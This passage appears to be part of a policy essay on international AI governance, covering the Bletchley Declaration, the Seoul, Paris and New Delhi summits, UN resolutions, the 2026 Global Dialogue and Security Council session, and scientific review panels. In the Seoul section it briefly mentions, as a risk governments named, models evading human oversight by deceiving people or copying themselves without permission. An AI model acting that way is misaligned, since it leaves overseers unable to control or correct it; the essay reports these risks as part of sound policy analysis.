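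Inviting China was the riskiest choice about the summit in domestic politics. Some British lawmakers asked why a technological rival and military threat should join talks on sensitive technology. Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. The first day went well for him, with China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, both calling for cooperation from the same stage (*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, 2023).

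However, China's presence seems to have narrowed the subject further, as governments found it easiest to agree on dangers they did not pose themselves. Frank observes that the discussion of cyberattacks kept to non-state actors, although many people in Washington worried most about the Chinese government. After so much effort to get China to attend, an argument about state hacking would have defeated the purpose.

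### The Declaration clause by clause

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) covers more than the summit's title suggests. The governments begin with the benefits of AI for health, education, food security and the climate. They then discuss AI systems already in use in housing, employment and justice, and affirm that human rights, fairness, bias and privacy need attention. They don't discuss frontier AI until the fourth paragraph.

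People remember the Declaration for a sentence in that paragraph, in which the governments recognise a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. "Deliberate" covers misuse and "unintentional" covers loss of control, the organisers' two subjects. The governments single out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mention disinformation as a risk that frontier systems may amplify. They give no probability or date. They are concerned partly because, they say, nobody fully understands the capabilities of these models or can easily predict them.

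This was still a notable statement for the United States and China to endorse together. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, welcomed it in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) as evidence of an international consensus that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm if developers didn't make safety a priority. But governments can agree that a danger exists without agreeing on its size, and a government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely could comfortably sign the sentence.

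The governments write that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature" and that international cooperation is the best way to address them. But they add that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and may classify risks according to national circumstances and their own legal frameworks. On frontier AI in particular, they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which commits them to identifying and understanding the risks, but to acting only if they think it appropriate.

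The governments support helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. They also affirm that those who develop frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which includes testing and evaluating their systems. They "encourage" developers to be open and accountable about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

Ó hÉigeartaigh praised this clause, and it gave critics a standard to quote at companies. But it assigns no one to judge whether a company has met its responsibility. Of the six tasks in governing frontier AI, it leaves testing models mainly to the developers and doesn't mention compelling them to stop.

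The agenda for future work has two parts. The first is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and keep it up to date. The second is for each country to make its own "risk-based policies", which may differ from those of other countries, supported by more openness from developers, better tests and more expertise inside governments. The governments also support an international research network on frontier AI safety and agree to meet again in 2024.

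The word "appropriate" occurs nine times in the Declaration, five of them in the phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate". It's hard to think of a policy that would breach such a text. A government could join the research network, attend the next summit, impose no duties on its developers, and say that its national circumstances called for nothing more, all without contradicting the Declaration. These qualifiers were probably needed to get the United States, China and the European Union to endorse the same text, since the three regulate AI in very different ways.

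Sources differ on the number of signatories, mostly because of the European Union. The list names 28 countries, including Britain, and the EU, for a total of 29. The UK Government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), gives the correct count in its text but begins with "28 countries" that include "the US, EU and China". RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) counts 29 countries plus the EU, which is one too many.

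New Zealand was invited to the Bletchley summit but had no representative there, RNZ reported. It joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, which raised the total to 29 countries and the EU. It had already signed one of the texts from the following summit, according to the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. Ministers could decide to join the declaration without the formal accession process that a treaty would normally have required.

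### What was agreed, promised and announced

In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) claimed four achievements: the Declaration, a scientific report, an agreement on testing and a continuing series of summits. These and the two-day summit's other results differed greatly in status.

| Outcome | Who took part | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Agreed, with no legal duty |
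| Scientific report on frontier AI | All the countries represented | Agreed; Britain commissioned it |
| Government role in testing new models | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Promised, as a plan that depends on each government's circumstances |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Britain | Announced by Britain alone |
| Summits in South Korea and France | The two hosts | Announced |
| Company safety policies | Six or seven companies | Published before the summit |
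| Legal force for voluntary commitments | Several participants | Discussed and deferred |

The testing statement came closest to changing who does what. Sunak had complained that companies were "marking their own homework", and the statement of 2 November was his remedy. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participating governments as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The list of governments does not include China, India, Brazil or any of the African governments at Bletchley.

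Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports that Wu attended the second-day meeting, which China's science ministry confirmed the day after it ended. His apparent absence had confused reporters, because he had been so visible the day before, but Britain hadn't listed him and he didn't appear in the group photograph. China joined the summit's agreement that AI poses risks but didn't back the statement on testing models, and the ministry declined to say why. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them.

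Officials described the testing agreement in stronger terms than its text supports. Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before release. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that countries and companies agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models". In the agreement's text, participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in the ability to run them. No company commits there to handing over a model by a set date, though the chair's summary records that companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

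The statement also divides the work among governments. Each takes a growing role in making sure that outsiders test the frontier models developed in its own country, and plans to share the results, where it can do so safely, with countries where people will use the models. This gave most of the responsibility to the US government, because most of the developers at the meeting were American. Governments elsewhere gained no right to the results and no power to delay a release if the results were bad.

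Even so, the press release that accompanied the statement, the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, describes a move away from leaving judgements of safety solely to the companies. That fairly describes the British institute's later work, though the institute worked on terms that the companies accepted.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, was to lead the scientific report, with advisers from the participating countries. South Korea was to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France was to host a full one a year later. Harris and Sunak had also each announced a national AI safety institute, which they could have done without a summit.

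### The companies' policies and the absence of a binding duty

A few days before the summit, AI companies published their safety policies at Donelan's request. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and the chair's summary adds Inflection. The government published a catalogue of 42 recommended practices the same day as the policies. One of these practices was "responsible capability scaling", the idea behind the frontier safety framework.

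Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, quickly compared the policies with the catalogue in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. For each of 42 practices, they gave a company 2 points if it met the practice, 1 if it perhaps did and 0 if it did not. Anthropic scored 82% of the maximum, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. A company that got 1 point for every practice would have scored 50%, slightly more than Meta.

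The details are more useful than the ranking. Only Anthropic had already published a policy on capability scaling. No company met the recommendation to prepare for the worst misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All of them met the recommendation to do safety research, which the reviewers suspected was too vague. The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and they give a practice as easy as doing some research the same weight as one that might stop a release. Still, the exercise showed that a government can get documents that outsiders can compare just by asking, though it can't make companies fill the gaps that way.

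Some participants thought this was not enough. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". According to the chair's summary, several participants suggested giving such commitments legal force in due course. The fifteen reviewers also called for regulation.

Sunak had answered this objection before the summit opened. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it wanted to encourage innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. In 2023 this was a reasonable argument against detailed rules, but it was less convincing against having any rules, because his own officials had just produced 42 practices specific enough for outsiders to mark companies against. A law requiring developers to publish a policy on each practice would have needed little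 foresight. The government instead noted that the practices were not policy it had to enact.

Participants at Bletchley also raised bolder ideas, and the chair's summary records several. Governments might treat a model as dangerous until its developer proved it safe, and make it pass through "gates" when it reached certain capabilities. They might also test models during training, well before release, and limit how often a system could fail or behave unexpectedly. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France, so later action can be judged against them.

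### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three government texts (Australian Government, 2024). Ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration and its annex on cooperation in safety science. The same governments had joined the testing statement at Bletchley. Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China took part in the summit (UK Government, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024) but endorsed none of the three texts.

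The ministers at Seoul were more exact about danger than governments had been at Bletchley, although the titles of the Seoul texts put "innovation" and "inclusivity" beside safety. They said a model could pose "severe" risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also committed to working on shared thresholds for such risks, similar to the "gates" participants had discussed at Bletchley, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

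Companies made a parallel promise at Seoul, in the pledge to publish safety frameworks with thresholds of their own.

France held the AI Action Summit jointly with India in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed the Paris statement. In it, they set priorities including wider access to AI, the future of work, avoiding market concentration and AI's energy use. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they described no catastrophic risk and set no thresholds. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, writes that speakers in Paris stressed AI's benefits over its risks, which disappointed some civil society groups.

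The United States and Britain did not sign, for different reasons. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government's official reason was that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

India held its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration dealt mainly with access to AI, skills, economic growth and the use of AI in science, and relied on voluntary schemes. It called in general terms for AI to be secure and trustworthy. It required little enough that the United States endorsed it even though the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government rejected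 global governance of AI altogether.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Catastrophic risk | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible | A shared statement that the risk exists |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); not China | "Severe" risks from weapons and from loss of human oversight | A plan for shared thresholds |
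| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | No specific risk described | Priorities on access, work and energy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | No specific risk described | Voluntary schemes to spread access and skills |

### Whether the summits drifted from safety

The summit series turned away from safety abruptly, between the Seoul and Paris meetings. A common complaint is that it began with safety and drifted steadily away, and the meetings' names fit that account, moving from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". The texts fit it less well. The Bletchley Declaration was never only about safety, since it discussed benefits and everyday harms for three paragraphs before mentioning frontier AI. In Seoul, ministers went further into catastrophic risk than the declaration had.

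The break is clearest in the plan for thresholds. In May 2024, governments and companies both agreed to work on them, and by the following year most of the companies' frameworks contained some. Governments had meant to consider shared proposals before they met in Paris, but the Paris statement contained none. Nobody had decided that companies should set the limits alone, but they did so, in their own way, because governments didn't do their half of the work.

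Some of the change responded to the critics of 2023. The organisations behind the open letter had asked for attention to workers, present harms and the concentration of power in a few companies, and the Paris agenda included work and market concentration. Countries that build no frontier models also have good reason to care more about access to AI than about the thresholds of a laboratory in California. Adding these subjects would not have amounted to drift if the summits had kept the work on frontier risk, but they also dropped the plan for thresholds, which was a real loss.

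Governments kept working on safety after they stopped writing about it in declarations. The scientific report and the testing institutes both continued, and neither needs a new communiqué every year. But the institutes can examine models but can't set limits for them, so their work doesn't make up for the missing thresholds.

Endorsements rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to about sixty and then more than eighty countries and organisations, while the content on catastrophic risk shrank. Vaguer wording can't be the whole explanation, because China and the United States both signed the Bletchley text and the United States refused the milder one in Paris. A new American administration with a different view of regulation had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. The hosts also had different aims. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted a larger share of the technology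 for developing countries.

The summit series was easy to redirect because it has no treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host chooses the subject, writes the first draft of the declaration and picks the guests, much as Britain did. That freedom let Sunak get a declaration on catastrophic risk within months of proposing a summit. It also meant that nobody was obliged to discuss the Seoul work on thresholds in Paris.

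Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If it wants to take up limits again, the obvious starting point is the ministers' paragraph from Seoul. The drafters of that paragraph had to imagine models that could do severe harm, but negotiators in Geneva could start with an existing model, Astra, which OpenAI has already placed above its own highest threshold for cybersecurity. They could ask whether they would have set the threshold in the same place.

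## Giving every state a say through the United Nations

The host of a summit chooses who attends, and most of the world's governments weren't at Bletchley. At the United Nations, all 193 member states have a seat by right, and in the General Assembly the vote of Saint Kitts and Nevis counts as much as China's. Since 2024, governments have used the UN to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting on AI governance that any member state can attend. They haven't used it to limit what companies may build, partly because the UN's organs have limited powers and partly because its members want different things from it.

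### Powers to recommend, bind and advise

The General Assembly, in which every member state votes, can recommend almost anything to governments but can't oblige them to do it. Its decisions bind only within the UN itself, for example when it creates a committee or approves a budget. If the Assembly passed a resolution urging states to license AI developers, any government could ignore it, though one that had voted in favour would face some embarrassment.

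When the Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can make decisions that bind every UN member without ratification. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. In 2004 the Council used this power to make every state pass laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In principle it could treat dangerous AI models the same way.

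The veto is a particular problem for AI because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, and both countries have one. The Council can't impose a limit on American or Chinese companies unless their own government at least abstains. The Council could still be valuable later. If the two governments had already done the harder work of agreeing on a limit, the Council could extend it to every other state at once, and a developer couldn't escape it by moving abroad.

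The UN's specialised agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), set technical standards and advise governments in their own fields. Most of their AI work aims to make different countries' rules compatible. In the UN transcript of a 2026 meeting, a WIPO speaker described this as letting different approaches work together without a single model of governance. This work can save a company from repeating the same test for each country, but it doesn't establish which results should stop a release.

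### From two resolutions to an annual meeting

On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States drafted it, more than 120 other states backed it, and it passed without a vote, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a report from the UN's economic and social department. The resolution encouraged governments to develop rules for AI and to narrow the gap between countries with and without the technology. The American representative who introduced it spoke of the "many existential challenges" that AI posed, in the words of a United Nations press release.

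That July, the Assembly adopted a second resolution, led by China, on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the text promotes shared knowledge, funding and assistance, and calls for a "fair business environment". China had an interest in that phrase because its companies can't freely buy the best American chips.

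Each resolution included enough of the other's subject for everyone to accept both. But one put safety first and the other put access first, and that difference has persisted in the UN's work on AI.

Meanwhile António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked a group of experts, the UN AI Advisory Body, for advice. The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* warned that the benefits of AI might stay with "a club of the rich". The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) repeats a UN finding that only seven countries, all of them developed, belonged to every significant international initiative on governing AI. The experts proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue to include other countries.

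Governments took up both proposals within days. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology, as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. In the Compact they promised to create the panel and the dialogue. They settled the details eleven months later, in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025.

| Step | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
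| US-led resolution on trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Recommendation to states |
| China-led resolution on capacity-building | July 2024 | Recommendation to states |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | September 2024 | Expert advice |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Political commitment by governments |
| Resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | Creates two UN bodies; no duties for states or companies to regulate AI |

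### A mandate to discuss

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), makes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Governments and other interested groups meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Safe, secure and trustworthy systems come first on the list of subjects, followed by capacity, social effects, compatibility between national rules, human rights, human oversight and open-source AI. The resolution doesn't mention frontier AI, thresholds or incidents.

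The resolution also gives the Dialogue no power to adopt rules. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, pick the main topics and write a summary afterwards. UN staff must support the work "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary donations. The resolution's only specific request to the private sector is to consider making such a donation, which the UN would then disclose.

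The resolution also excludes military AI, and negotiators widened that exclusion as they revised the text. In June 2025, the UN General Assembly's second draft only described the Compact's commitments as belonging to the "non-military domain". The third draft added that the resolution did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. By 17 July, the fourth draft had extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final resolution kept those words. This last change matters most in practice, because without it the scientists or the Co-Chairs might have been able to raise military AI later.

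A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, covers military AI and in turn excludes civilian AI. But a frontier model can have both civilian and military uses. OpenAI's Astra, for example, could be as useful to an army looking for security flaws as to a criminal gang or a bank's security team. Under the civilian mandate, delegates could discuss a terrorist who uses a commercial model to prepare a biological attack, but not a defence ministry that trains its own model for cyberwar.

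States probably had to exclude military AI to get a forum at all. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) lists military applications among the areas of AI already too politicised for many states to make progress on together. Bletchley's discussion of cyberattacks was limited to non-state actors for much the same reason. But governments have some of their strongest reasons to race in military AI, so any limit that came out of the Dialogue would leave a large and dangerous gap.

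### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in full on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is more than four fifths of the UN's members and nearly six times the number of countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. By either count, no earlier intergovernmental meeting on AI governance had come close to including every country.

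Hearing each of the 163 delegations for five minutes would have taken more than thirteen and a half hours, before any company, scientist or campaigner spoke. The organisers therefore did much of the listening in advance. They held six months of consultations and received about 1,600 written contributions, a figure given in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* at the opening of the meeting. The news site IT-Online reported that more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

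In the consultation, governments ranked capacity-building first among the subjects, while most other groups put safety first. Governments can do this without thinking frontier AI is harmless, because most of them have no frontier developers to regulate and their ministers answer to voters who want jobs and hospitals now. A forum in which governments set the priorities therefore won't necessarily spend its time on the most capable models.

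The two-day agenda had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gaps between countries, safe and compatible AI systems, and human rights and oversight. Safety shared its theme with making national rules compatible. At the session on safety, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and methods to verify them, which went well beyond anything in the Dialogue's mandate.

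*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, reviewed governments' statements and found many calls for coordination, but very little on which forum should stop AI development from becoming a danger to peace or security. Governments also differed on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Japan's statement, so this wasn't simply a division between democracies and the rest. The scholars thought the theme that could produce commitments was access to the technology, along with each country's ability to set conditions on that access.

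### What the Co-Chairs found, and what they asked of companies

The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their eighteen-page summary on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
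- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

The list is weak because it is so hard to object to. It omits loss of control and help with weapons, the two dangers that governments singled out at Bletchley. The third area would affect companies, because a developer would have to consider children and rights from training onwards. But the four areas include no call for developers to test models, report incidents or hold back releases, and no mention of a body that could check compliance.

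The summary also has less standing than a summit declaration, because the Co-Chairs wrote it on their own responsibility and no government endorsed it. The "convergence" it reports is their judgement of what they heard. On human rights, that judgement seems generous, given how many statements left the subject out. The Co-Chairs were franker about the disagreements, writing that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

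Several groups had wanted more from the Dialogue. Six months before Geneva, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, suggested that it could deliver a framework for evaluating frontier AI. Civil society groups asked the Co-Chairs to include red lines, uses of AI that governments would prohibit outright, but the four areas of convergence contain none. The groups' list, in CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. It also included the use of AI in lethal force, which the ban on military subjects would largely have excluded from discussion.

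After the meeting, Aneja and Gupta (2026) criticised it in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* for lacking the authority to turn discussion into action and for leaving out much of the role of frontier companies. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that the UN concentrates on the demand for AI and neglects its supply. This seems fair as a description of Geneva, since helping a country use AI well doesn't change what a laboratory decides to build. But most of the 163 delegations came for that help, and far fewer would soon have been attending if the forum had ignored them to talk about three or four American companies.

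### The Security Council hears from the companies

On 23 September 2026, two weeks after the Co-Chairs published their summary, the heads of some of those companies addressed the Security Council. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that the Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023, when China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired another meeting in 2024. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the 2026 meeting, and the speakers included Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

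Altman's request was mostly about who should decide. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people should shape them. The industry "must not accept too much technological risk" because of the size of the benefits, according to his remarks in The Journal's *'We will slow down as much as necessary'*. These statements are notable coming from the head of OpenAI, but governments would need much more detail to turn them into a rule.

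Amodei was more specific. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for an international ban on using AI to make biological weapons, shared standards for model tests, better methods of evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. He also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, although the company's own policy lets competitors' behaviour affect how long it waits.

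Bengio challenged the premise behind such qualifications. He told the Council that governments shouldn't believe companies that say they have no choice but to race, because the race is "the product of choices" the companies make (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). He is right that nobody forces a company to train its next model, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma also choose freely and still end up racing. His remedy, binding international rules, is the right one for such a dilemma, so he disagrees with the executives less about what to do than about how much blame they deserve in the meantime.

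The permanent members' answers differed widely. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Barrot wanted an international framework to regulate the technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and an early "consensus-based global governance framework" (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). He also criticised American efforts to build chip supply chains that exclude China.

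The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted each government to develop its own expertise and international cooperation to be limited to sharing good practice. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. These press accounts don't include Russia's answer, but the American refusal was enough to determine what the Council could do.

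No resolution or other agreed text appears in any of the press reports. The executives had brought their requests to the only UN organ able to bind states, but the government with legal power over their companies was refusing to let it act. The session was of some use because it put Amodei's four requests in front of foreign ministers, but they remained requests. Anthropic could have begun on some of them, such as publishing every serious incident, without the Council's help.

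### Equal standing and how strict a text can be

Many of the countries that pressed for the Dialogue value it for its legitimacy, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* explains. The UN is the only forum in which every country can take part in making the rules. This is fairer to countries that share the risk. It also helps with enforcement, because a company can put a data centre in a country that no group of rich states has consulted, and a government will more readily enforce a standard that it helped to write.

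A common objection is that a text everyone must accept will contain very little. The Center on International Cooperation calls this the central tension in any universal process. Suppose each government has a limit on how strict a text it would accept, from 0 for no duties to 10 for a ban on training new models. If every government must consent, the text can be no stricter than the lowest limit, and adding governments can only reduce that minimum or leave it unchanged.

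The UN's size isn't necessarily what keeps its texts on frontier AI weak. An agreement that includes the United States can't be stricter than the United States will accept, whether 193 states negotiate it or ten. The United States is the government most firmly opposed to international control, and any useful agreement would have to include it, so negotiating in a smaller group wouldn't help much at present.

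A group that leaves out the United States can avoid the limits it places on an agreement. During the General Assembly in September 2026, more than 20 leaders endorsed a call by the prime ministers of Norway and Finland for mandatory, independent safety tests before companies deploy new models, and for international reporting of incidents. The leaders also asked UN members to explore creating a new international institution. Their requests were much stronger than anything from Geneva. But neither the United States nor China joined, so most of the models the group wants tested belong to companies outside its members' jurisdiction.

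Smaller groups seem better at being specific, because a few governments with similar laws can settle details that would take 163 delegations years. Protecting children was a prominent theme both in Geneva and at a summit of advanced economies that France hosted the same summer. The commitments at the French summit included chatbots suited to the user's age and coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse material, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. These are much more specific than saying that child protection needs attention throughout an AI system's life.

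The UN does have an advantage that the example leaves out. The numbers in the example can change, because a government may accept a stricter text if it gets something in return. Developing countries want computing power, training and access to good models, while some richer ones want rules on dangerous capabilities. Both groups are represented at the UN but not at the G7. A country might, for instance, agree to report incidents and protect model weights in exchange for help in running a national computing centre. Such a bargain can't easily persuade the United States, which already has the computing power and the models.

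The General Assembly could also act without consensus. A majority could pass a resolution recommending tests and thresholds over American objections, which would show how isolated the United States was. But the resolution wouldn't oblige anyone to test anything, and it might lead the United States to stay away from the Dialogue altogether. For now, most proposals for the UN's role are more modest. One from Geneva, a "Dialogue of Dialogues", would suit the UN, which is good at bringing governments together but bad at making them act. It would connect the many existing initiatives without creating a supranational regulator, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

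### What New York has to produce

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task than the first because governments have to agree on the wording of its conclusions. In Geneva, two ambassadors could write a summary of what they had heard. Resolution 79/325 requires the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

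The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, took office on 16 October 2026, 199 days before the meeting opens. They must take account of contributions from companies, scientists and campaigners, but governments alone will agree on the common understandings. Since it was mostly the other groups that ranked safety first, the common understandings will probably lean further towards capacity-building than the debate in Geneva did.

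A list of topics covering capacity, children and compatible rules would satisfy the resolution, and governments could agree on it fairly easily. If the Co-Chairs also want something on frontier AI, South Korea could offer the paragraph on severe risks that ministers endorsed at the 2024 Seoul summit. But China never endorsed that paragraph, and the United States now rejects the whole approach, so a plan for shared thresholds looks unachievable by May.

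Reporting of serious incidents has better prospects. Amodei asked the Security Council for it, the Norwegian and Finnish initiative includes it, and Fu Cong's emergency response mechanisms would hardly work without it. Even the Trump administration has agreed with China on a channel for warning each other of high-risk incidents, though it may well object to a version for all 193 UN member states. A common understanding on reporting would give governments an agreed purpose to write into their own laws, though it wouldn't itself oblige companies to report anything.

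Under the resolution, the Assembly may also decide at the September review whether the terms of reference of the panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments that want the Dialogue to survive therefore have a reason to make the New York text easy to accept, even if that means leaving out frontier AI again.

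## Finding out how dangerous the models are

Before governments can agree on limits for frontier AI, they need some shared idea of how dangerous the models are. Companies hold most of the direct evidence. Since 2023, governments have asked scientists to review what companies and researchers have published, and have employed specialists to test the models. Every government can use the same review, but it depends on experiments that other people chose to run and publish. Specialists can produce new evidence by testing a model if the company provides it.

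### Two reviews and who writes them

The scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. The latest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. In July, the UN's scientific panel published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) after about three months' work. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

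| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers; an independent team writes | The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts; the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
| Who leads | Bengio | Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa |
| Secretariat | The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | The UN's office for digital technologies |
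| Subject | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and social effects of AI, except military AI |
| How it handles disagreement | The writers weigh reviewers' comments; the chair has final responsibility | The members need broad consensus, but none has to endorse every point |

Governments have limited control over what either report says. The advisers they nominate to the International AI Safety Report give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. The UN panel's members write their own report, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government.

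The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining and the other 72 member states not voting. The United States insisted on a recorded vote, and only it and Paraguay voted against the appointments. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, citing his links to state institutions and a state-owned bank.

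The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so it couldn't stop the appointments, and two Americans sit on the panel anyway. But its opposition may still matter, because the panel's mandate is to analyse existing research, which gives it no right to demand anything from a developer. It would help if the American government encouraged companies to cooperate, but that's unlikely. The International AI Safety Report has a milder version of the same problem, since the 29 countries that nominated advisers include China but not the United States.

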